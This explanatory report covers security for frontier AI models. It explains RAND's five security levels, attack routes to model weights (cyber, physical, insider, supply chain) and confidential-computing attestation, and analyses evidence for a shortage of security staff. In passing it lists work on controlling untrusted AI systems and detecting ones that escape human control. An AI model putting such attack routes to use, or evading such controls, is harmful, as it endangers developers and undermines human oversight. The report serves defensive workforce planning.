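# Security talent gaps in frontier AI: scarce skills and the shortage of policy staff

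## What frontier AI security protects, and from whom

Frontier AI security protects the most capable AI systems from theft, sabotage and unauthorised use. It covers the software, the machines that run it, the buildings that house those machines and the people with access to any of them. Some of the leading developers are still essentially startups selling a product over the internet, yet they must plan for attackers that include the intelligence services of large states. Few people know both how such startups work and how to defend against such attackers, and companies, governments and research groups compete to hire them.

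"AI security" can also mean using AI to attack or defend other systems. Lahav and Nevo, in *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk from early 2025, called this "AI for security" and distinguished it from "security for AI", which protects the AI systems themselves. Meserole (2026), in testimony to the US Congress also titled *The AI Security Landscape*, dealt mostly with AI for security, specifically how AI models' new ability to find and exploit software flaws by themselves affects water, energy and health care. *AI and International Security*, by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), covers a broader subject, the balance of power among nations. Someone who works on that question may never touch a company's defences, so a count of "AI security" jobs means little unless we know which meaning is intended. The shortage at issue here is of people who protect AI systems.

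### What there is to steal

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights using huge amounts of data until the program that uses them gives useful answers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the study on which most later work builds, concentrated on the weights because they are the product of all the expensive data, research and computing time that go into a model. RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs far less, under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word) on the estimate RAND used. Someone who steals the weights can therefore use the model for only the cost of running it, without paying to train it.

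Training has since become more expensive. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) put the cost of frontier training runs at close to $1 billion. These runs use chips that the US tries to keep from rivals through export controls. The article also pointed out that the most attractive target is often a model the public has never seen, because companies use new systems internally for months before releasing them.

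Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the owner's controls. A company that sells access to its model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut off a customer, but none of these controls work on a copy running in someone else's data centre. Lahav and Nevo add that anyone with direct access to a model can strip out many of its safety measures fairly easily.

Stealing a model's weights is therefore quite different from stealing AI chips. The owner notices when chips are missing, the thieves have only the chips they took, and the police may recover them. Someone who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice. The copy can be duplicated at almost no cost, and nobody can recall it. By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

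Frontier model weights run to terabytes, and their size helps the defender. A one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to leave through a channel capped at one megabyte a second, so RAND's stricter designs include hardware that limits how fast data can flow out. The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and a serious nuisance to legitimate users.

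Algorithmic secrets are much less bulky. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines them as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a new way of cleaning training data or a trick for making a finished model run faster. Such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a stolen method can replace a good deal of hardware. Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, while stolen methods help with every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them.

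Methods are also much harder to guard than weights. A company can keep weights on a few closely watched servers, but its methods are spread across code, slides, chat messages and researchers' memories. Participants in the follow-up's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

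### Five levels of attacker and defence

RAND's 2024 study sorted attackers into five classes by what they can spend on one operation, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the attacker definitions, which show how steeply spending rises from one class to the next.

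| Level | Attacker it should stop | Upper size of the attack | Example of what RAND asks for in staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic ability to respond to incidents |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Qualified people available at all times |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Experience of well-resourced, persistent attackers |
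| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Ability to find software flaws nobody has reported |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material |

For hiring, the step from SL3 to SL4 matters most. A good corporate security team is used to dealing with criminals and disgruntled employees, but RAND says that an SL4 team must also have specific experience of dealing with state intelligence services. The top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 operations of SL4 size a year.

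The lower levels of RAND's scale describe common practice, but the upper ones are informed judgement. RAND built the scale from a review of published attacks and interviews with 32 experts, including six government specialists and eight senior security staff at frontier companies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder a top state.

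The same goes for the time needed to reach them. The usual rough estimates are one year for SL3, two to three years for SL4, and at least five years, with government help, for SL5. In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and said that some of the work, such as rethinking how companies build data centres, might take years. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described a task force of about 40 people, which she co-leads, that aims to give US companies the option of SL5 within three years. She said in the same talk that the industry was not on track to meet that goal.

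### Where the companies stand

Companies do not publish a verified security level, so public estimates come from outsiders and scattered hints. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed, based on her own dealings with the industry, that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some much further behind. Google gave a rare first-hand statement at about the same time in its Gemini 2.5 documentation, which AI Frontiers quotes as "aligned with RAND SL2". The latest estimate, in the article *Closing the AI Security Gap* from about mid-2026, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3.

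These assessments may well reflect a steady climb from SL2 to SL3 in a year, but two people's impressions and one company's description of itself are too little to establish a trend. Nobody has published an audit behind any of them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* itself reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the case is still awkward for a claim of SL3, which is supposed to cover suppliers as well as the company's own staff.

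Comparison is harder because the companies do not use a common standard. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a mixture of standards and differed over when a model needs stronger protection. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind adopts the goals of RAND's security levels but not their concrete measures. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could help someone do serious harm and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. It also says that the whole field would have to adopt SL4 together.

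There is no real dispute that current best practice at frontier companies falls short of SL5, the top security level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says this, and adds that on the default path AI will probably be automating AI research before any company reaches SL5. The most reasonable reading of the evidence is that the better companies can resist most criminals, but none could count on keeping out a state that had made stealing the company's model a priority.

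### Why one defence needs three kinds of skill

RAND's study lists 38 routes an attacker could take to the weights, in nine categories. Five of the categories, covering 20 routes, are mainly digital: running unauthorised code, compromising passwords and other credentials, breaking or bypassing the access controls, and attacking the AI software itself. Of the other 18 routes, ten involve getting at equipment, signals or isolated networks, by means ranging from planted devices and wiretaps to an armed break-in. Three go through suppliers, and five use human intelligence methods such as bribery, extortion or placing a candidate in a job.

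Two examples show how these skills overlap. For about $180, anyone can buy a USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of the computer it plugs into, even if that computer has no network connection. How the cable takes over the computer is a cyber problem, but getting it onto an engineer's desk is a physical one, or a human one if somebody has to talk an employee into using it. Lahav and Nevo also describe an intruder who gets past the lock on a hotel room where someone has left a laptop. The intruder may be able to attack the laptop directly, or may hide a camera and wait for the owner to come back and type.

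Some attack routes are hard to imagine without a background in intelligence. For example, electronic equipment gives off faint radiation that can reveal what it is processing. A researcher published the method in 1985, but according to Lahav and Nevo, several states had been using it since the Second World War. A company that hired only from the open computer security world would have had no defence for those forty years, because none of its staff would have known about the method.

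Suppliers are another security risk. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, the attackers put backdoors into 18,000 organisations and then chose more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, for further intrusion, as Nevo recounts in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*.

Strength in one area of security does not make up for weakness in another. RAND says that spending more against malicious code does nothing about an unguarded door or an employee under pressure, and each can be a separate path to the weights. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo says that top states can "combine digital, physical, and insider attacks". Attacks through people are a greater concern for algorithmic secrets than for weights. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence as their first concern,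 and engineers have already taken secrets out of AI companies.

Specialists also have blind spots. RAND found in 2024 that even some senior security experts did not know of certain state techniques, or assumed they would not work. In the 2026 study, some participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray signals were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential against states. This is thin evidence, from only 20 participants, and the doubters may be right about cost. But it suggests that a team drawn entirely from one profession will tend to buy the defences it already knows.

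### Who employs these people

The central employers are the companies that hold the weights. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Meserole runs, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies with written policies on severe AI risks, adding xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, the South Korean company Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates to those six. It lists the protection of weights as a common element of the policies. Cloud providers and chip makers are relevant employers too, since much of the hardware is theirs. Thiergart urged people who wanted to help to join the companies' own security teams, because those teams have to put the defences in place.

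*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's 2025 proposal for a national programme, assigns government work to the National Security Agency (signals intelligence), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (which vets people for access to secrets), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce. The proposal rests on the view, common in this literature, that SL5 is out of reach without government help.

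Think tanks and specialist firms make up the rest. RAND has a centre on AI, security and technology, which Nevo directs, and the Institute for Security and Technology hosts the SL5 task force. Irregular, a firm formerly called Pattern Labs, attacks AI companies' systems at their request to find weaknesses and also audits their security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the whole field, brought together authors from RAND, Irregular, the large cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, the Hoover Institution and a startup that monitors AI agents.

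This is a small circle. The people who know most about the work are, for now, also the people who would do it, sell it or get funding to study it, which affects how far to trust their account of what the field needs. Nevo is an author of both RAND studies and of the agenda. Lahav is an author of the 2024 study and the agenda, and a co-founder of Irregular. The agenda discloses that several of its recommendations match services Irregular sells and could enlarge the market for them. RAND sent the paper to independent reviewers for that reason.

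## What counts as a talent shortage and how it is measured

People in the small field of frontier AI security use "shortage", "need" and "bottleneck" almost interchangeably, although each calls for a different remedy. When they say the field is short of staff, they may be describing quite different situations.

A talent shortage exists when employers cannot fill posts at the pay and conditions they offer. An unmet need is work that ought to be done but that nobody has funded a post to do. A bottleneck is the stage of a process whose capacity limits the output of the whole process. A field can have any one of these without the others.

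### How a shortage can last

American economists argued over the word "shortage" in the 1950s, when employers complained that they could not find enough engineers and scientists. Blank and Stigler (1957), in *Demand and Supply*, treated demand and supply as schedules that list a quantity for each level of pay. On this view, "we need 500 more engineers" is incomplete without a salary. Employers who want more engineers than they can get will bid up salaries until enough people come forward or enough employers give up. Looking back on the debate, Freeman and Salzman asked what exactly a shortage is if wages move freely.

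*Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (Arrow and Capron, 1959) attributes shortages to rapid shifts in demand, such as the jump in demand for engineers and physicists when the US set out to overtake the Soviet Union in space. Arrow had worked out the mathematics a year earlier, in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (1958). In a labour market, he wrote, a shortage means that firms want to hire more workers than they can find at the wage they currently pay. If demand jumps once, wages rise and the vacancies eventually disappear. If demand keeps growing, the wage needed to fill every post keeps rising, and the actual wage rises too but doesn't catch up.

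For a single occupation, Arrow's model reduces to two equations. Let *X* be the number of vacancies and *p* the going salary. Employers raise the salary in proportion to their vacancies, so d*p*/d*t* = *kX*, where *k* measures how quickly they react. Rising demand adds *e* vacancies a year, and each unit increase in salary removes *m* of them, so d*X*/d*t* = *e* − *mkX*. Vacancies eventually settle at *e*/(*mk*), and the salary then rises by *e*/*m* a year.

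For example, suppose demand for a certain specialist grows by 20 posts a year, every extra $1,000 of salary removes two vacancies, and employers raise the salary by $500 a year for each post they cannot fill. Once there are 20 vacancies, employers raise the salary by $10,000 a year, which removes as many vacancies as growth adds. The shortage therefore stays at 20 for as long as demand keeps growing. If employers react twice as fast, adding $1,000 a year for each unfilled post, the shortage falls to 10, but the salary still rises by $10,000 a year.

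Arrow's full model links many occupations, because employers can often replace one kind of specialist with another and workers can move to better-paid jobs. He proved that pay usually rises in all the linked occupations, even those where demand has not grown. If his model holds for security work, hiring by AI companies could raise pay for security engineers at banks.

The model also implies a test, since a lasting shortage of this kind should come with rising relative pay. Blank and Stigler applied such a test to American engineers and, according to the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, found that engineers' salaries had fallen since 1939 relative to the pay of doctors, dentists, lawyers and factory workers. By this test there was no shortage, regardless of what employers said. It was also hard to argue that employers were holding engineers' pay down, because engineers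 moved freely between them.

### What RAND found in 2014

Libicki, Senty and Pollak (2014) applied this reasoning to cybersecurity in *Hackers Wanted*, a RAND study. They reviewed earlier reports and the economic literature, and interviewed people at five US government organisations, five educational institutions and three companies, along with one outside expert. Demand had risen sharply after the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia and the discovery of Chinese intrusions into the US Department of Defense. Because training new people takes years, pay had risen sharply too, as the theory predicts.

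RAND described the shortage as a growing difficulty in finding and keeping qualified people "at what are considered reasonable wages". This definition doesn't specify who decides what is reasonable. An employer who thinks $250,000 is too much will report a shortage, even if another employer can fill the same kind of job by paying that amount.

The difficulty was mostly confined to the top 1 to 5 percent of the workforce, the people who could detect a skilled, persistent intruder or find the hidden software flaws such intruders use. They could often earn more than $200,000 to $250,000 a year, and they were more likely to be in their thirties than their twenties, because the best-paid jobs also required experience in management or marketing. Large organisations met the rest of their needs by training their own staff, but smaller ones hesitated because they feared that the people they trained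 would leave.

Libicki and colleagues expected the general shortage to correct itself as more students entered the field. They warned that drastic measures would take five to ten years to work and might then leave too many narrowly trained people. Twelve years later, the warning looks sensible for ordinary cybersecurity jobs, where advertised posts have fallen steeply. There is less reason to expect the shortage to correct itself at frontier AI companies, which mostly need people from the top few percent.

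### Three unfilled jobs

Suppose a frontier AI company offers $400,000 for someone who has defended networks against a state intelligence service, and the post stays empty for a year. This is a shortage by definition. If the company raised its offer to $600,000 and hired someone from a rival, the rival would then have the vacancy. If it hired from a bank or a defence contractor, AI security would gain a person, but the previous employer would lose one. If suitable people would accept $600,000 but the company will not pay it, the limit is what the company is willing to spend on security. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know who turned the job down and why.

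A shortage can also arise when a government agency cannot fill a similar post because the law caps the salary well below what companies pay. The agency cannot end this shortage by offering more. In Arrow's equations *k* is zero, so vacancies grow as long as demand does, and rising pay elsewhere draws away the agency's existing staff. RAND found in 2014 that government pay bands were most likely to hold salaries below market rates for the best people, so agencies could be short of them even when companies were not. Some agencies worked around this by hiring beginners and training them. A larger supply of experts would help an agency with a salary cap only if some of them would accept the capped salary.

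In the third case, a security researcher argues that somebody should design tests for data centres that claim to meet SL5, but no company, agency or foundation will pay for it. There is no vacancy and no salary on offer, so in the economists' sense there is an unmet need but no demand. If ten people were trained to do the job, they would have to look for other work. *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* (Butz, Bloom and colleagues, 2003) similarly warns that, in science as a whole, adding workers without also adding jobs at least ten years out would be destabilising.

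Whether a need exists is also a matter of judgement. The experts who disagreed about soundproofed rooms in AI companies would also disagree about whether those companies need people to design them. It is easier to establish that a vacancy exists, because an employer has committed money to filling it.

### Finding the bottleneck

Whether a job is a bottleneck depends on how it fits together with other jobs. Suppose that better protection for model weights depends on three teams working in sequence. Researchers can produce 10 proposals a year, engineers can turn 3 a year into working systems, and a third team, which writes standards and persuades companies, can get 6 a year adopted. The whole process delivers 3 a year because engineering is the bottleneck.

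If the research team doubles its capacity from 10 proposals a year to 20, the process still delivers 3, and the backlog of unbuilt proposals grows by 17 a year instead of 7. If engineering capacity doubles from 3 to 6, output also doubles. Hiring more engineers after that would not raise output, because adoption is also limited to 6 a year.

The engineering team in this example may have no vacancies, perhaps because its budget covers only the people it already has. It would then be a bottleneck without a shortage. The research team may have spent a year failing to fill two posts, which is a shortage but does not slow the process. Anyone who used job advertisements to find the bottleneck would therefore pick the research team by mistake.

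The arithmetic assumes that all proposals are alike and that each team's speed is fixed. Real researchers might produce designs that take half as long to build, which would raise the engineers' output without new hires. So a claim that one kind of worker is the bottleneck also needs evidence about the other stages, ideally the capacity of each stage, or at least signs that work is piling up before the slow one. Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, describes AI security work as passing from research through engineering to adoption, but does not give the capacity of any stage.

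### What vacancies and pay can show

Vacancies are the most direct evidence of a shortage. Good vacancy data would include the pay offered and how long each post had been open. Most published figures are counts of job advertisements, which are much easier to collect.

CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 advertisements for cybersecurity jobs in the US in the first nine months of the year, down 26.4% from 320,210 in the same months of 2025. Coker (2026), in *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low*, noted that the drop was especially large for leadership jobs such as chief information security officer. CyberSN, a staffing firm, labels its figures "Postings, not people". Fewer advertisements may mean that employers want fewer staff, but may also mean that they fill posts faster, recruit privately or have stopped advertising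 jobs they could not fill.

SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) gives a quite different picture of demand for experienced staff than CyberSN's figures do. It reports AI Workforce Consortium figures for the G7 countries, where senior-titled roles grew by 65% and junior ones by only 5.9%. The share of cybersecurity advertisements asking for AI skills doubled in a year, from 14.2% to 28.5%. The two sets of results may be compatible, since they cover different countries, and senior analyst and chief security officer are different jobs.

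Job advertisement counts are an even weaker measure of shortages in frontier AI. There are so few relevant jobs that one company's hiring plan could noticeably change the total, and a company looking for counterintelligence staff may prefer to ask its contacts rather than advertise.

Pay is better evidence than complaints in one respect, because employers have to spend money to raise salaries. Pay should be compared among similar workers, as Blank and Stigler did, because a boom can raise everyone's pay at once. For AI security, this means comparing security staff with other engineers at the same companies. If the security engineers' salaries were rising faster, that would be good evidence of a shortage. However, we can't use pay to detect shortages in posts with capped salaries or to identify needs that nobody has funded.

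### ISC2's worldwide gap

The best-known figures on cybersecurity staff come from surveys of employers and workers by ISC2, a membership body that certifies cybersecurity professionals. ISC2's *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) estimated that 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide and 10.2 million were needed, a gap of 4.8 million after rounding. News reports and training companies have often repeated figures like this as if they counted job vacancies.

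To estimate the cybersecurity workforce gap, ISC2 asked people in the field how many cybersecurity staff their organisations required to secure themselves properly. It estimated a worldwide total from the answers and subtracted the number of people already working in the field. The gap can therefore include staff whom organisations had neither budgeted nor advertised for. By the definitions used here, it mixes shortages with unmet needs, and unmet needs probably make up a large share.

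In 2024 the workforce grew by only 0.1%, or about 5,000 people, while the gap grew by 19%, or more than 750,000. The increase therefore came almost entirely from a higher estimate of how many staff organisations required. Respondents may have been right that threats had grown, but they also had a reason to overstate the need, because more colleagues would make their jobs easier and a survey answer didn't commit their organisations to hiring anyone.

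These totals are also easy to confuse. *Addressing the cybersecurity workforce staff shortage* (Henriquez, 2022) reported that the workforce had grown by 11.1% to 4.7 million, "representing an additional gap of 464,000 more jobs". Growth of 11.1% to 4.7 million is an increase of about 470,000 people, so the 464,000 appears to be the number of people who had joined the workforce, not an addition to the shortage.

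In December 2025, ISC2 stopped publishing its estimate of the workforce gap. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) attributes this change to respondents now seeing a lack of critical skills as more important than a lack of people. Of the survey's record 16,029 respondents, 59% reported critical or significant skills needs on their teams, up from 44% a year earlier. The share who thought their team had the right number of staff rose from 30% to 34%.

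The answers about causes are more useful than the old total because they distinguish a lack of candidates from a lack of money. Asked why their teams lacked skills, 30% of respondents said they could not find people who had them, 29% said they did not have the budget to hire enough people, and 10% said they could find the right people but could not afford them. Only the first group describes a lack of qualified candidates. The second describes unmet need, and the third describes a shortage at a salary the employer could in principle raise.

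Other results fit poorly with a general shortage. In the same survey, 39% of respondents reported hiring freezes in their organisations' cybersecurity teams, 36% reported budget cuts and 24% reported layoffs. ISC2 also lists stagnant wages as one reason for discontent in the profession, but a lasting shortage should have raised wages.

The SANS Institute (2026) likewise found, in a survey of almost 1,000 people, that skills gaps had overtaken headcount gaps. The agreement between the two surveys is some evidence for this, but SANS sells training and ISC2 sells certificates, so both stand to gain if employers decide that their existing staff need more skills.

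Even if ISC2's total were exact, it would be little help in assessing the frontier AI security workforce. An error of 1% in a workforce of 5.5 million is 55,000 people, hundreds of times more than the number who work on the problems described in this section. Most of the 5.5 million protect ordinary organisations from criminals, while SL4 requires experience with state intelligence services. A survey of cybersecurity staff would also miss most guards, building designers and counterintelligence officers.

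ISC2's breakdown of skills doesn't help much either. AI was the most pressing skills need, named by 41% of respondents, but this can mean knowing how to use AI tools to spot intruders, which has little to do with protecting a model's weights. The breakdown by industry is perhaps more relevant. A third of respondents in cloud services reported cybersecurity layoffs, so some people with related skills were losing their jobs while AI companies were looking for specialists.

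### Chaver's head count

Chaver's estimate for Coefficient Giving is much closer to the subject. It covers five problems: keeping models confidential and free from tampering, controlling who may use them, verifying how computing power is used, working safely with AI systems that nobody fully trusts, and detecting and stopping AI systems that operate outside human control. Chaver estimates that about 120 people have made significant contributions to this work with the largest risks in mind. Many also do other work, so their combined effort probably equals that of 40 to 60 full-time workers.

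Chaver got these numbers by listing the organisations working on each problem and estimating how many people at each one contributed to relevant projects. The ranges for the five problems add up to 88 to 150 people, with a midpoint of 119. Of these, only 30 to 40 work on protecting weights and algorithms from theft, and 1 to 5 work on detecting and responding to AI systems that escape control. By comparison, Chaver estimates that 150 to 200 people work on protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks, which is not one of the five problems.

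Chaver calls the investigation "relatively shallow" and says that it probably missed independent and non-public research. Missing non-public research is a serious limit because much of the work on protecting weights happens inside companies and governments that do not publish it. The count is also meant to cover people who advance the field, so it may not include an engineer who keeps a company's access controls running. The number of people employed to protect frontier AI must therefore be larger than 120, perhaps much larger.

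The conversion to full-time workers is even rougher. Chaver does not explain the method, and the contributor figures do not account for how much time each person spends. The estimate is best read as an informed guess that the number of full-time people is in the dozens, rather than the hundreds or thousands.

Even an exact count of workers would not by itself show a shortage, which also depends on how much work there is and how many posts employers want to fill. Chaver claims an unmet need, arguing that more people should join because the problems are important and few people work on them. Chaver also says which kinds of experience are most limiting, but the head count cannot support that ranking because it sorts people by problem, not by occupation or stage of work.

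### How the claim of a shortage spread, 2019 to 2023

Much of the concern about a shortage of AI security staff began after Open Philanthropy struggled to hire a full-time information security expert to help the organisations it funded. It began looking in February 2018 and had found nobody more than a year later. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser described the search in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) and encouraged readers to consider the career. Senior people in the profession had told them that it was a "seller's market", in which good candidates could choose among large, interesting projects that paid six to seven figures.

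Zabel and Muehlhauser acknowledged that the role they were trying to fill was unusual. It involved several organisations with different needs, did not match a recognised job title and would carry less professional prestige than a job at a large technology company. They also knew too little about security to judge candidates easily, and were wary of hiring someone who would learn the weaknesses of the groups they funded. Most of these obstacles come from the conditions of the job, so the difficulty of filling it does not show how many qualified people there were.

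One reader made much the same objection in the comments, having hired security consultants a couple of times and found it challenging, but "within the normal limits of how challenging hiring always is". The commenter thought someone could find help with securing cloud servers, perhaps at $200 an hour or more. The reply was that Open Philanthropy wanted something closer to a security officer, who could think through unfamiliar threats, including attacks by states, and build partly custom defences. It had tried a few consultants without success. Both accounts are plausible, and together they resemble RAND's finding five years earlier that ordinary skills were available at a price but people near the top of the skill range were scarce.

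Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that demand for such people in work on catastrophic risks, mostly in AI, was about 3 to 15. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years, and could plausibly exceed 75. In the comments, one of them added that there would probably be fewer high-impact jobs in security than in AI policy. Chaver's figure of 40 to 60 full-time workers suggests that the field has grown at least as fast as they expected, although Chaver counted people already working, whereas they guessed at the number of jobs.

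80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, made information security one of its priority career paths in 2023. Its article *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* gives two pieces of evidence about demand. 80,000 Hours staff had spoken to people at key organisations, particularly AI companies, who often said that security roles were important and hard to fill. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics had also projected that jobs for information security analysts would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031.

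The projection is not evidence of a shortage, because employment can grow quickly while supply keeps up. The conversations are more relevant because they were with the employers in question, but 80,000 Hours did not say how many posts were open, what they paid or how long they had been vacant. Its judgement was also not fully independent of Zabel and Muehlhauser's earlier one, since they had discussed their reasoning with 80,000 Hours staff before publishing, and the 2023 article recommended their post as further reading.

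80,000 Hours also argued in 2023 that the career had limited personal downsides, because someone who never found a job in a high-impact organisation would still have valuable skills. But advertised cybersecurity jobs in the US were down by a quarter in 2026, and junior roles are growing slowly across the G7. A beginner who trains for frontier AI security and cannot find a job in the field therefore has a weaker market to fall back on than the article assumed.

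## Cyber and hardware skills

Most complaints about scarce technical staff in frontier AI security concern experienced people in a few specialities. According to *AI security*, a 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours, the field lacks people in general, but demand is most acute in infrastructure security, hardware and verification. Verification means checking that companies and governments keep to rules about AI, for example by tracking chips or confirming what a training run did. The guide also mentions the rare people who combine deep security experience with a real understanding of machine learning. Chaver gives a similar list: mid-career security engineers from frontier companies, national security or hyperscalers (the largest cloud providers), and people with deep experience of the software and hardware that run AI models.

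The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked projects, not people, but their rankings hint at the skills the field would need.

| Speciality | 80,000 Hours | Chaver | Related project ranked in Gekker and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure and network security | Infrastructure among the most acute shortages | Among the scarcest | Permission rules for AI agents, 3rd in importance |
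| Hardware security | Among the most acute shortages | Among the scarcest, for people who know AI systems | Tamper-resistant module for weights, 8th in importance |
| Cryptography and confidential computing | Cryptography especially valuable | Not listed separately | Confidential computing, 4th in importance |
| Red-teaming at state level | Red-teaming and national security experience especially valuable | Needed to test new defences | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming, 2nd in cost-effectiveness |

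These lists are informed opinion, and neither 80,000 Hours nor Chaver gives vacancy figures for any speciality. Both refer readers to the same career adviser, Heron, so they may have drawn on some of the same contacts.

### What the specialists do

Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a guide for applicants to its security teams, describes how the company divides this work. The infrastructure security team looks after the clusters, the large groups of linked machines that train and run models, at several cloud providers and on the company's own premises. It decides which machines can communicate, what data may leave the network and who can operate the machines. An identity team issues and renews the credentials that let people, programs and AI agents reach model weights, customer data and training data. These two teams largely determine how far an intruder with one engineer's password can get.

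Hardware security starts with firmware, the small programs inside processors, network switches and other components that run before any other software. An attacker who alters the firmware can keep access to a machine even after all the software above it is reinstalled. The standard defence is a secure boot chain. The chip holds a key that nobody can change and uses it to check the signature on the first piece of firmware, which then checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. If a signature is wrong, the machine does not start. Anthropic's hardware team builds these chains for many kinds of component and looks for flaws in the firmware that suppliers deliver. Few employers other than chip makers, server makers and the biggest cloud companies need this work, which may be why so few people can do it.

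Cryptography matters most when a model is running. Companies routinely encrypt files in storage and data crossing a network, but a processor normally has to work on unencrypted data, so anyone who controls the machine can copy the weights from its memory. Confidential computing prevents this by having the processor encrypt whatever it writes to memory and decrypt it only inside the chip, so even the machine's administrator sees scrambled data.

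Before sending a machine the key to the weights, the owner has to be sure that the machine really has this protection. The usual procedure is called attestation:

1. When the machine starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The owner's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software.
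4. If both are right, the server releases the key to the weights.

An attacker who had swapped the operating system would produce the wrong fingerprint and get no key. But the scheme fails if someone can extract the chip's secret key or turn its debugging functions back on, so its designers need to know hardware as well as cryptography. In a May 2026 job posting, Anthropic sought an engineer to build, among other things, automatic proof that these functions are off in its working machines.

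Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Many AI red-teamers test models, for example by trying to get forbidden answers out of them. Chaver regards AI red-teaming as comparatively well staffed and funded. People who can imitate a state intelligence service, by finding unreported flaws, combining several of them and staying hidden for months, are much harder to find. Chaver says that organisations developing new defences need this skill to make sure their designs withstand attack. The work has no agreed standard, so a company may struggle to tell whether its testers matched a state or only a competent criminal. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study thought a specification would be good value, although the study's co-authors at Irregular sell this kind of testing.

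### What an AI cluster changes

A security engineer from a bank or a cloud company would recognise most of this work. 80,000 Hours says that the methods and mindset are similar, as are some of the problems. The scale of the machines is different, and so is the way the people around them work.

A frontier model is spread over far more hardware than a bank's most valuable database, which can sit on a few guarded servers. The model is too large for one chip's memory, so the company splits the weights over many chips, and it needs thousands of chips to train the model or serve its customers. These chips constantly exchange data, so a defence has to cover the links as well as the chips. The work in Anthropic's May 2026 posting included encrypting the connections between processors, making attestation work across many machines at once and extending the same protection to the AI chips.

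At this scale, small error rates become serious. Suppose that attestation wrongly rejects a healthy machine once in 10,000 attempts. A company with ten servers would hardly notice. But if a training run can start only when 10,000 machines all pass, the chance of success is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%, so false alarms would block nearly two starts in three. Security can also slow the work. If encryption slowed each of 10,000 chips by 5%, the lost computing power would equal that of 500 chips. An engineer used to adding security checks wherever they might help would have to learn how each one affects reliability and speed.

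Researchers at AI companies also need unusually broad access, because their job is to change the model and the code that trains it. Thiergart said in 2025 that some researchers still had model weights on their laptops, although she expected companies to move the weights entirely into data centres. She also thought that separating information as strictly as secret government programmes do would make AI companies too unproductive. Anthropic describes its operating-system security work as balancing extreme security requirements against what researchers need. This might mean building a system that lets a researcher run experiments on the weights but not copy them, which is harder than refusing access.

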